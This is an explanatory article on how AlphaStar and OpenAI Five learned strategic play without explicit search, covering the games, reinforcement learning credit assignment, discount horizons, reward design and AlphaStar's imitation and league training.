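# AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: strategic play without explicit planning

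## What do StarCraft II and Dota 2 demand of a player, and what would count as planning?

DeepMind built AlphaStar to play the video game StarCraft II, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. Both programs learned to play at or near the level of the best human players. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II's official online ladder, the same year. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) places it above 99.8% of ranked players.

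The programs that had beaten champions at chess and Go chose their moves by search, playing out possible continuations and comparing where they led. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did not search during a match. Each fed what it had observed into a neural network, and the network's output determined the next action. Yet people who play these games well constantly talk about plans, so this section specifies what the games require of a player and what "planning" might mean in them.

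### The two games

StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players, who act in real time instead of taking turns. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas, which the player uses to construct buildings. The buildings produce an army and unlock new technologies. A player who loses every building loses the game, which can last from a few minutes to an hour. Before the game starts, each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Most professionals specialise in one race. Players call running the economy and making large decisions about the army "macro", and the fine control of units in a fight "micro".

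Dota 2 is played by two teams of five on a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, chosen from more than a hundred. The teams have bases in opposite corners, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a large structure in the other's base. Three roads, called lanes, connect the bases, with defensive towers along each. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes in a constant stream. Killing creeps earns gold, which buys equipment, and experience, which unlocks stronger abilities, so a hero left undisturbed for ten minutes becomes much stronger.

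Both games hide most of the map under a "fog of war", so a player sees only what lies near friendly units and buildings. Researchers call this partial observability. In StarCraft II, it means players have to scout. A player might send a unit across the map, glimpse a half-finished building before losing the unit, and have to work out from that what army will arrive in four minutes.

The sheer size of the games is the usual way to convey their difficulty. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, which over a 45-minute game comes to about 20,000 decisions for each hero. Berner and colleagues give the comparison with board games, and the figures for StarCraft II come from Vinyals and colleagues:

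| Game | Decisions in a game | Options at each decision | What a player sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 80 | about 35 | the whole board |
| Go | about 150 | about 250 | the whole board |
| Dota 2, as OpenAI Five played it | about 20,000 per hero | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero | the area near its own team |
| StarCraft II, as AlphaStar played it | thousands | about 10^26 | the area near its own units |

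These numbers depend on how actions are encoded at least as much as on the game. The Dota 2 range comes from a count over the two games against OG. On an average step, only about eight of the available actions differed in kind (move, attack, cast this spell), and the rest come from multiplying those eight by possible targets, spots on the ground and split-second delays. The StarCraft II figure is large because of a similar multiplication. One AlphaStar action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. The action can select any subset of the player's units, and an army of 80 units has about 10^24 subsets. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, had counted about 10^8 options in the same game for an interface that imitates mouse clicks.

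In an early account of its system, OpenAI (2018) observed that most single actions in Dota 2 have little effect, while almost every move in chess or Go is strategic. The delay between a choice and its reward is a harder problem. If five heroes group up to take a tower and the benefit arrives five minutes later, about 2,250 decisions come in between.

### What players mean by strategy

A StarCraft II player opens with a build order, a memorised sequence of what to construct and when. Every item in it involves a trade-off. For example, building more workers now increases later income but leaves the player with fewer soldiers in the meantime, and a good opponent will try to attack during that period.

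Dota 2 involves a similar trade. A team that gathers to attack towers gains control of the map, which helps it later, but its heroes aren't collecting gold while they do it. OpenAI saw its system make this trade in a way that matched a common professional strategy. The system also repeatedly gave up the lane easiest for it to hold in return for control of the lane easiest for its opponents. The professional commentator Blitz said he learned that idea only after eight years of play, when a professional team explained it to him.

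In both games, strategy also depends on the opponent. An early all-out attack tends to beat a player who has put everything into the economy. Heavy defences beat the early attack, and a player who focuses on the economy outgrows one who builds heavy defences. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the program, compares this to rock-paper-scissors because no single strategy is best. A player has to scout, guess what the opponent will do and adjust.

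Researchers picked these games largely because they seemed to require planning. In *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, Vinyals (2016) wrote that an agent would need memory, "an ability to plan over a long time" and the capacity to change its plans on new information. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues trained standard learning agents on the full game, but the agents made no significant progress. OpenAI's researchers also expected games this long to need fundamentally new methods, such as learning at several levels, with broad goals set at the higher levels and detailed actions chosen at the lower ones. But after its early successes, OpenAI reported that existing methods "can yield long-term planning" at sufficient scale.

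"Planning" in that sentence describes how the play looked. It says nothing about what computation produced it.

### The terms

Both systems learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. The program chooses its actions using a policy, a function that turns everything the agent has observed so far into probabilities over its next actions. Here the policy is a neural network, written π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), where o is an observation and a is an action. For a hero standing near an enemy tower, the policy might give a 70% probability to attacking it, 20% to stepping back, and the remainder to all other actions. The program then picks one action at random according to these probabilities and repeats the process a fraction of a second later.

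A value function estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation onwards:

V = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

Here r is the reward at each step, E means the average over the ways the game might go, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes distant rewards count for less when it is below 1. AlphaStar's main reward was the game's result, scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with γ set to 1. A value of 0.5 therefore means a 75% chance of winning, if one ignores draws. Training makes an action more probable in similar situations when it leads to more reward than the value function predicted, and less probable when it leads to less.

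This kind of learning is model-free because the agent never learns or uses anything that predicts the next state of the game. Model-based learning uses such a predictor, called a model. Given the current position of every unit and the order "attack the tower", a model predicts where the units will be a second later, and a program can chain these predictions to calculate the order's later effects. A representation that supports such predictions, inside a network or outside it, is called a world model.

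The fog of war makes memory necessary, and both systems used an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network whose hidden state carries information from one step to the next. In StarCraft II, this state can keep track of an enemy building that a scout saw three minutes ago. When an enemy hero vanished into the fog in Dota 2, OpenAI Five's input also continued to show the hero as last seen, along with the time since.

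In self-play, an agent trains in games against current or past copies of itself. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 this way and used no recorded human play to train its policy. In imitation learning, a policy trains to predict what people did in recorded games. For example, it predicts a player's next command from the opening minutes of a StarCraft II replay, and training corrects its errors. AlphaStar started with imitation learning.

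### Attack the tower or retreat

In the first game against OG, two of OpenAI Five's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, began attacking a tower in the bottom lane. The human team's heroes closed in and chased them off, but half a minute later OpenAI Five's creeps destroyed the tower. Berner and colleagues ask whether, in such moments, their agent had planned to take the tower or was just doing as much damage as it could over the next few seconds. A player who turns back when the human heroes come into view might have reached that decision in three different ways.

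In **explicit planning**, a programmed procedure uses a model to generate possible futures and compares them before acting. In an invented example, the procedure plays out a hundred continuations of "attack" and a hundred of "retreat", filling in the hidden parts of the map with guesses. After "attack", the tower falls in 30 continuations and a hero dies in 60. After "retreat", the tower and the heroes mostly survive. The procedure scores the outcomes, averages the scores for each option, and picks "retreat". AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, worked broadly like this, with learned networks to suggest moves and score positions.

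**Internal look-ahead.** Through training, some of the network's internal activity has come to represent what would follow from staying, namely that the enemy heroes will arrive before the tower falls, and this activity lowers the probability of "attack". Nobody has programmed a simulation, and the network runs as it does on every other step. The influence on the choice matters as much as the forecast, because a network can contain information about the future that doesn't affect its actions. To establish internal look-ahead, a researcher would therefore want to alter the representation and see the action change.

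With a **stored estimate**, the network doesn't represent any future events. In many earlier games, staying in situations of this type (two heroes, a damaged tower, several enemies close by) turned out worse than the value function had predicted, so training made leaving more likely. When a situation of the same type comes up, the network's output favours "retreat". The value function's expected result might also drop from 0.20 to 0.12. That number estimates future reward, but it doesn't represent heroes arriving or the tower falling.

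In these two systems, the stored estimate affects play only through the preferences it helped train into the policy. Neither system used its value function to pick actions during a match, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that AlphaStar does not need one after training. The three can also be combined. For example, a search that stops after ten seconds of simulated play still needs a stored estimate to score the positions it has reached.

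All three retreats look the same from the outside. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) recognised this difficulty and distinguished the mechanism of planning (explicit look-ahead) from its effect (foresight). They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to copy a planning program almost perfectly, just because the network contains no search procedure. They instead judged planning by behaviour, looking for three signs: coping with unfamiliar situations, learning from little data, and playing better with more time to think.

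Their model-free network showed all three in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. It solved 99% of test levels, against 84% for a rival network designed to simulate futures, and it solved considerably more levels when it had extra steps to compute before moving. That last result is hard to explain if the network only recalls a stored estimate, since extra time should then help little. But good behaviour on a puzzle is indirect evidence about mechanism, and later researchers examined the networks' internal workings. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation that predicts the network's own actions about 50 steps ahead and has a causal effect on what it does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*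 (2025) likewise reported non-behavioural evidence of learned planning in a model-free agent.

So "model-free" describes how an agent learns but doesn't specify what its network ends up computing. It is unclear how far this carries over to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. Unlike a StarCraft II or Dota 2 player, a Sokoban player sees the whole board, and the boxes move only when the player pushes them.

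Neither system planned explicitly during play. OpenAI stated that its system used no search. Vinyals and colleagues present AlphaStar's lack of a model as an advantage, describing a model-free approach that "sidesteps the difficulties of search-based methods due to imperfect models". The one exception was OpenAI Five's choice of heroes before the match. A separate program looked up the network's predicted chance of winning for each of 4,900,896 possible line-ups, then searched through the remaining picks, assuming that the opponents would always make their best reply.

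AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had no built-in procedure for considering the future, yet they traded gold for territory and soldiers for income, and beat people who had spent years learning when to make such trades. Stored estimates might fully explain this play, or the networks might have learned some form of look-ahead. Knowing how they were trained doesn't settle the question, because training rewarded results regardless of how the networks reached them.

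## How did OpenAI Five learn to act for rewards many minutes away?

When a Dota 2 team groups up to attack a tower, its heroes give up gold for a reward that may arrive 2,250 decisions later. Each hero moves, fights and retreats many times before then, and the reward doesn't show which choice led to it. Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) argued that practical learning algorithms discount the future, which makes them less useful when a decision and its consequences are far apart in time. OpenAI Five's learning algorithm also discounted the future.

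### From observation to action

Every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values describing what its team could see. Most gave the position, speed, attack damage and recent health of individual units, up to 189 at a time. Others covered spells, items, the nearby terrain and the time until certain creeps would next appear. Berner and colleagues supplied all this as numbers instead of screen images because drawing every training game would have required many times more computation.

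The first layers of the network compressed these values into a single vector. An LSTM with 4,096 units then combined the vector with the hidden state from the previous step. The LSTM accounted for 84% of the network's 159 million parameters. The network used the new hidden state to calculate probabilities for the available actions and, separately, an estimate of future reward, called the value. The program then drew one action at random according to these probabilities, such as "attack" with the tower as the target. Hand-written scripts handled a few other choices, such as buying items.

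OpenAI Five ran five copies of the network, one per hero, with the same parameters but separate hidden states. Teammates share everything they see, so the copies had almost identical inputs, and each needed an extra input identifying its hero. Just before the LSTM, the copies pooled a quarter of the entries in their vectors by taking the largest of the five values for each entry, so information that only one copy received could still reach the others.

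### One round of training

OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself. In 80% of games both sides used the latest parameters, and in the other 20% the opponent was an older version. An agent that plays only its latest self can lose the ability to handle other styles of play, a problem Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse. Each time the current agent beat an older version, that version became less likely to be chosen again, so the agent more often faced versions that could still beat it.

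The training games ran at about half speed and could take up to two hours. At first, the machines playing them sent their data for training only when a game ended. By that point the network had been updated thousands of times, so the data came from an outdated policy. Berner and colleagues found that updates based on such data were often useless or harmful. They switched to sending segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of game time, during the game, and each segment supplied 16 samples of 16 steps. This kept the data fresh, but a segment would rarely contain both a strategic decision and its result.

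The amount by which an action turned out better than the value function had predicted is its advantage, written Â, and each update raises or lowers the action's probability accordingly. A batch of games is a noisy sample, though, and a large change based on one batch can ruin a policy that took weeks to learn. To prevent this, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, divide an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the policy that played the game. If w is this ratio, training maximizes the average of

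min(wÂ, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where "clip" holds w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. OpenAI set ε to 0.2.

Suppose the old policy attacked the tower with probability 0.50 and the attack had a positive advantage. Raising the probability to 0.60 makes w equal to 1.2. Any further increase leaves the formula's result unchanged, so this batch pushes the probability no higher. If the advantage were negative, the batch would push it no lower than 0.40. Because the formula takes the minimum, it still counts the whole loss when an update has made a good action less likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues scored a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. Their method averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit.

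The full objective also penalized errors in the value function and gave a small bonus for spreading probability over several actions, which kept the agent trying alternatives. At the peak, each update averaged results from 1,536 graphics processors over nearly three million time steps.

### How credit travels backwards

PPO limits how much each update changes the policy, and the advantage determines the direction of the change. The simplest way to estimate an advantage is to wait until the game ends, add up all the rewards that followed the action, and subtract the value function's prediction. This estimate is right on average, but in any one game the total also depends on thousands of later decisions by ten heroes, and the variation they cause hides the effect of one early choice.

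The alternative is to look a single step ahead:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

This is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. It is much less noisy, but it is only as good as the value function. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blend the two approaches:

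Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the next step counts, and with λ = 1, the sum equals the full discounted rewards minus the prediction. OpenAI used λ = 0.95, so each further step counts about 5% less than the one before. A change in value 20 steps later (2.7 seconds) has about a third of the weight of an immediate one, and by the end of a 34-second segment the weight is around two in a million. The fall of the tower, 2,250 steps after the heroes decided to group up, therefore adds nothing directly to the advantage of that decision, and the agent can learn the connection only through V.

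The value function learns this gradually, over many games. Five minutes of play fill about nine segments, and the tower falls in the ninth. Training on that reward raises V for the situations just before it, when five heroes are standing beside a damaged tower. In later games, the eighth segment ends in similar situations. No tower has fallen yet, but training uses V at the end of a segment as an estimate of later rewards, and that estimate is now higher. V therefore rises for situations in which the heroes are still walking towards the tower together. After many more games, the increase has spread back through the seventh and sixth segments to the moment when the heroes gathered. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because one estimate serves as the target for another.

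Berner and colleagues describe the same arrangement for an extra output that predicted the winner. In the last segment of a game, this output was trained to predict the true result, and in every earlier segment it was trained to predict the network's own estimate at that segment's final step.

Once V is higher for a team that has gathered, the decision to gather gets credit almost immediately. In an invented example, V is 1.50 while the heroes are scattered and 1.56 a few seconds later, when they have begun to converge. The actions in between have a combined advantage of about 0.06, so training makes them more probable even though no reward has arrived. In the ideal case Schulman and colleagues describe, an exact value function "would turn temporally extended response into an immediate response". Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) similarly write in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment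 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that values turn a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present.

This process requires no model of Dota 2. The training games supplied the consequences of actions, and V summarized them in one number that didn't record whether the expected reward was a tower, a kill or gold. The process is enough to produce the stored estimate described earlier, but it doesn't show whether the network also learned to represent future events.

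Training involved several very different stretches of time:

| Steps | Game time | What the stretch limits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 seconds | how far back an update traces the influence of the LSTM's memory |
| about 20 | 2.7 seconds | how far ahead the advantage estimate mostly looks |
| 256 | 34 seconds | how much continuous play a segment contains |
| 6,300 | 14 minutes | how far ahead rewards carried substantial weight by the end of training |

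Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) point out in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that the agent learned to play hour-long games while gradients ran back through only 2.1 seconds. Bootstrapping explains how actions could get credit over longer periods, but not how the LSTM learned what to remember. If the agent observes a fact in minute three that helps in minute six, no gradient connects the two moments, so training can't directly reinforce storing it.

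The network's hidden state carried over from step to step for the whole game, and a network that has learned to preserve a fact for two seconds may well preserve it for longer. The input also reduced the need for memory because it included the last seen state of enemy heroes who were out of view. It is hard to say how much the agent relied on its hidden state and how much on the input.

### How far ahead rewards counted

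Berner and colleagues convert γ, the discount factor, into game time with the formula

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds, and H is the discount horizon. A reward t seconds away keeps a fraction of its weight equal to γ^(t/T), or roughly e^(−t/H). By the end of training γ had reached 1 − 1/6300, which gives a horizon of 6,300 × 0.133, or about 840 seconds. A tower that falls in five minutes then keeps e^(−300/840), about 70% of its weight. The agent's first horizon was 60 seconds, and at that setting the same tower would have counted for less than 1%.

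| Horizon | Weight of a reward 1 minute away | 5 minutes away | 12 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 180 seconds | 72% | 19% | 2% |
| 360 seconds | 85% | 43% | 14% |
| 840 seconds | 93% | 70% | 42% |

These horizons were unusually long. In June 2018 OpenAI compared horizons by half-life, the time over which a reward loses half its weight. It had by then increased its agent's half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes, while the longest in the original PPO paper was half a second.

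A short horizon makes sense early in training. Schulman and colleagues treat lowering γ as a way to reduce noise in the estimates, with the drawback that it ignores late effects. A beginner's choice to group up is a poor predictor of what will happen ten minutes later, because the beginner will play those ten minutes badly anyway. Berner and colleagues expected only skilled agents to plan far ahead, and they lengthened the horizon as training went on.

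To test whether longer horizons helped, OpenAI's researchers took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with several different horizons, including 180 seconds for comparison. They then measured how often each resulting agent beat the original. The win rate rose with the horizon, up to the longest ones tested, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains got smaller. The researchers concluded that their training could assign credit accurately over these periods.

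This is good evidence that the algorithm could learn from rewards many minutes away. If bootstrapping had failed over such long delays, giving those rewards more weight would have added only noise, and play should have stayed the same or become worse. But the experiment measured win rates, so it doesn't show which decisions improved, or whether the agent represented the tower's fall or just had a better stored estimate. Horizons longer than six minutes also weren't necessary, since a later agent, described below, surpassed OpenAI Five without ever exceeding that length.

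### What counted as a reward

A game of Dota 2 has only one result, at the very end, and OpenAI didn't leave the agent to learn from that alone. Near the start of the project, team members who knew the game drew up a list of events that players generally regard as good or bad, and gave each a number. Some entries went to every hero on the team, others only to the hero involved:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
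|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying the first tower in a lane | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | that hero |
| Dying | −1 | that hero |

By these numbers, 1,000 gold is worth 6, more than winning. The program adjusted the rewards in two ways. It subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so that both teams could not gain at once. It also multiplied everything except the reward for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes become so powerful late in the game that their rewards would otherwise far outweigh the earlier ones. After 30 minutes, 1,000 gold is worth only about 1.3.

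With five heroes, credit also has to go to the right teammate. OpenAI used a setting called team spirit, τ, to mix each hero's own reward ρ with the team's average ρ̄:

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Say one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.76 and each of the others 0.06. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. Full sharing matches the real aim of the game, but it also rewards heroes for things they had no part in. In small-scale tests, no sharing (τ = 0) worked best at first, but a τ of about 0.5 soon did better. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 while training OpenAI Five.

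The list of rewards affects what we can conclude from OpenAI Five about credit assignment. By rewarding the agent for destroying towers, the designers supplied much of the link between destroying towers and winning the game, one of the longest in Dota 2. The agent mostly had to learn how its actions led to gold, kills and towers seconds or minutes later.

Berner and colleagues tested how much this help mattered by training an agent whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost, with a horizon of one hour. They rated it with TrueSkill, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. A hand-written bot scored about 100, the win-only agent reached 155, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. The win-only agent beat the bot consistently, but it needed far more play than an agent with the full reward to reach a given level.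 Its early game was weak, but it had learned to coordinate fights late in the game, as one would expect if credit spreads backwards from the final result and hadn't yet reached the opening.

So bootstrapping could carry a single signal back from the end of a game far enough to produce competent play. Nobody knows whether it could have produced a champion, because the win-only run was much smaller than OpenAI Five's and was never repeated at full scale.

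### When the agent stopped finding better rewards

Bootstrapping can only pass back rewards that the agent has received. At one stage, OpenAI's agents kept all five heroes together in a single lane and fought whoever came. This won fights and brought quick rewards, but it gave up the gold and experience from the other two lanes. Any hero that left the group on its own did worse in the short run, so small changes to the policy seemed to make it worse. The strategy was a local optimum, meaning that it was better than any similar strategy but worse than a very different one.

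OpenAI responded by randomly assigning each hero to certain lanes in each training game and deducting 0.15 from its reward for every second it spent elsewhere. This kept the heroes apart long enough to collect the resources in the other lanes. But Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without the assignments, found little benefit, and concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary.

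OpenAI used a similar method on a related problem, teaching the agents to fight Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. Roshan killed the early agents whenever they approached it, so by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned to stay away. Randomizing Roshan's health, sometimes down to almost nothing, made early victories possible and so gave the value function rewards to propagate back to earlier states.

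### Ten months of training

OpenAI Five trained for about 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019. OpenAI (2019) estimates that the system played 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself. By the time of the match with OG, updating the network had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a full day. Berner and colleagues estimate that these updates made up about 30% of the cost. Running the games and choosing actions took most of the rest.

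The algorithm needed this much play partly because it learned so little from each game. Training on the same data two or three times, instead of the usual once, could halve the speed of learning. Larger batches helped, but making them eight times as large made early training only about 2.5 times as fast.

During those ten months, Dota 2's publisher kept changing the game, and OpenAI kept changing the agent's inputs, actions and size. Starting again each time would have been too expensive, so the researchers developed techniques they called surgery, which moved a trained network into a new design without losing its skill. For example, to add an input for the time until certain creeps appear, they could connect it to the existing network with weights of zero. The enlarged network would behave exactly as before, and further training could change those weights if the information proved useful.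 They introduced new actions gradually, in a growing share of the training games. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (2019) counts 18 major operations of this kind.

After OpenAI Five beat OG, the researchers trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game, network and code. Rerun took two months and 150±5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's total compute. It won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when they stopped training it. Surgery had saved the project a great deal of time, but the repeatedly altered network had settled at a lower level than a fresh one could reach. Rerun's compute figure also excludes the compute used to discover the design it started with.

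One problem with Rerun shows how much depended on the value function. The Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and anyone can pick it up. Rerun's play got worse once its heroes started using the item, but kept improving without it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the sudden transfers made rewards too erratic for the network to learn reliable values. OpenAI Five had encountered the item only after its heroes were sharing all their rewards, which would have softened the effect.

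### Scale in place of hierarchy

OpenAI Five never used hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns at several levels, though its developers had expected to need it. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". It attributed the wins over OG, after defeats by professionals in August 2018, to eight times more training compute. The later version won 99.9% of games against the earlier one, but they played on an update of Dota 2 that only the later one had trained on. The two versions also differed in more than training compute, because OpenAI doubled the size of the LSTM days after the defeats and kept adding inputs and actions in the following months.

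OpenAI Five learned to make good decisions about rewards minutes away without a built-in hierarchy, which many researchers had thought would be necessary. OpenAI didn't train a hierarchical agent for comparison, so hierarchy might still have improved the agent or reduced the compute needed to train it.

Later work found settings in which scale was not enough. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained agents on fixed datasets of up to a billion steps from long simulated robot tasks. None of the four standard methods they tried could solve all four tasks, and much larger networks didn't fix this. They blame bootstrapping, which trains each estimate on a later one, so errors build up along the chain. Looking further ahead before relying on an estimate helped, as did choosing intermediate goals.

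OpenAI Five had more favorable training conditions. It constantly played new games with its current policy, so acting on a wrong value estimate produced games that revealed the error. Its advantage estimates drew on about 20 steps instead of one, and its designers added smaller rewards before the final one for winning. Park and colleagues' results suggest that these conditions mattered as well as the amount of play.

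The same questions now arise with language models, which may take a hundred turns to finish a task and receive one reward at the end. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, catalogues 56 recent methods for assigning credit in language models, some for the words and steps of a single response and others for the turns of a longer task. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT* (2025) traces failures on long chains of written reasoning to a λ of 0.95, the value OpenAI Five used, because the final reward fades to almost nothing before it reaches the early words. It recommends training the value function with λ = 1.

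Many developers have dropped the value function. They let a model attempt the same problem several times and give every step in an attempt the same credit, based on how that attempt compares with the others. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared this approach with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better with small batches, and the longer the task, the larger the batch the other approach needed to match it. By that standard, even OpenAI Five's batches of three million steps were modest, since each held only about 150 full games of Dota 2. Without a value function, all 20,000 of a hero's decisions in a game would have received the same credit.

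## How did AlphaStar learn its strategies, and how much came from human players?

AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recordings of people playing StarCraft II. It then trained by reinforcement learning against opponents from a league of agents that DeepMind trained together. Its main reward came only at the end of the game, with no points for an extra base or a larger army, and the recordings provided much of the guidance that this reward lacked. OpenAI Five learned without recordings of human games, but its designers helped it with rewards for gold, kills and towers.

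### From observation to command

AlphaStar's input was a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with properties such as type, health and position, plus a coarse map and some totals, such as the minerals in stock. A transformer network processed the list, representing each item using information about all the others. For example, the representation of a damaged soldier could reflect the enemy tanks nearby. "Scatter connections" then placed each unit's information at its position on the map, and an LSTM combined everything with its memory of the game so far.

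A network can't have a separate output for each of 10^26 actions, so AlphaStar assembled every action in parts. In simplified form:

P(action) = P(type) × P(delay | type) × P(units | type, delay) × P(target | type, delay, units)

AlphaStar might first choose to attack, then how long to wait before looking at the game again, then which twelve soldiers to send, and then which enemy building to target. It chose the soldiers with a pointer network, which selects entries from the input list and so works for an army of any size.

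Vinyals and colleagues tested these design choices by adding them one at a time to a simpler network, training each version on human games only, and measuring how often it beat the "elite" bot that comes with StarCraft II. The simplest network never won. Letting it choose its own delays brought the win rate to 7%, then the pointer network brought it to 36%, the transformer to 71%, and scatter connections to 87%.

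### Copying human players

The recordings, called replays, came from players in the top 22%, with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 3,500. At each step of a replay, the network received what the player could see and assigned probabilities to the possible commands. Training then raised the probability of the command the player had given.

The network also received a summary of the player's strategy, written z. It listed the first 20 units and buildings the player constructed, in order, and recorded which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point in the game. With z as an input, one network could learn many strategies without blending them. If z described an early attack, the network learned to predict the commands of players who attacked early. In 10% of cases the researchers set z to zero, so the network also learned to play without being given a strategy.

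A second round of imitation used only 16,000 games, all won by players rated above 6,200, and raised the win rate against the elite bot from 87% to 96%. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019) reports that the imitation stage took about three days for the preliminary version that DeepMind showed in January 2019.

The agents could build every unit in the game, and their play varied between games. Their average rating of 3,699 put them above 84% of ranked players. That is impressive for pure imitation, but it is close to the minimum rating for players whose replays were included and far below the ratings of players in the second round. One likely reason for the gap is that good players' games contain few examples of how to recover from a beginner's mistakes.

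The results of imitation also depend on how much weight each command gets in training. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, rebuilt much of AlphaStar at the Chinese company Tencent, using about 310,000 replays. When they trained on the replays as recorded, their agent beat the elite bot in 68% of games. Most recorded commands are routine and few define a strategy, so they gave rare commands more weight and common ones less, which raised the win rate to 85%.

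A replay records a player's commands but not the reasons for them. A player may build anti-aircraft defences because a scout saw an unfinished factory and the player worked out what would arrive in two minutes. The network learns only from the observations and the resulting command. It can learn to build defences after such a sighting without representing the coming attack, so some of AlphaStar's apparent foresight may be copied from human players.

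### Learning from the result

Reinforcement learning began from this copied policy. Training did not discount the result of the game, so a win counted as much for a decision in the second minute as for one in the tenth. As with OpenAI Five, training relied on a value function, but DeepMind had to modify the standard method in several ways to make it work for StarCraft.

The first difficulty was old data. Each agent played 16,000 matches at once, on machines that fetched new parameters every ten seconds, and training used each stretch of play twice. By then the policy had changed. V-trace, an existing method, corrects for this by giving each action a weight:

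ρ = min(π_new(a) / π_old(a), 1)

Suppose the old policy retreated with probability 0.5 in some situation and the current one would retreat with probability 0.1. The weight is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so what happened after the retreat has a fifth of its normal influence on training. This keeps training from overemphasizing choices that the policy now makes much less often.

Over a series of actions, however, these weights multiply. If each is 0.8, a result ten steps later keeps only 11% of its influence. In StarCraft the weights can also fall when the old and new policies do effectively the same thing. For example, the two policies may send an army to slightly different points, which the formula treats as different actions. Vinyals and colleagues reduced the problem by applying the correction separately to the action's type, its delay and its remaining parts.

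DeepMind also trained the value function with TD(λ), which blends short-term and long-term estimates much as OpenAI Five's advantage formula did. It did not correct for the data coming from an older policy, so the value estimates partly describe that policy. This makes them slightly wrong but much less noisy.

The researchers added a new method, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), for good decisions that later mistakes spoil. Its estimate of the return from step t is

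Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if the next action turned out at least as well as expected, and
Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) if it did not.

In an invented example, an agent starts building aircraft when its expected result is 0. As the plan develops, the estimate rises to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The agent then flies the aircraft into enemy defences, the estimate drops to −0.5, and the agent loses the game. Training on the final result of −1 would discourage the decision to build aircraft. UPGO instead follows the game only as long as things go well, so it stops at 0.4, the estimate just before the mistake. The decision to build aircraft gets an advantage of +0.4, and the flight into the defences gets −0.9.

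Vinyals and colleagues tested these methods by training agents against a fixed set of opponents. Agents trained with V-trace alone won 49% of games. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and then adding UPGO raised it to 82%.

Giving the value function the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own during training made a larger difference. Without the opponent's observations, the win rate fell from 82% to 22%. An agent that attacks may meet an army it had no way of seeing. A value function with information about that army already predicts a poor result, so training doesn't attribute the loss to whatever small decision the agent made just before the fight. The policy still had to choose its actions using only what a player can see.

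AlphaStar needed only 55 million of its 139 million weights to play a match, because play did not require the value function. The program that faced human players had no built-in component for scoring options such as "attack" and "retreat" and comparing the scores.

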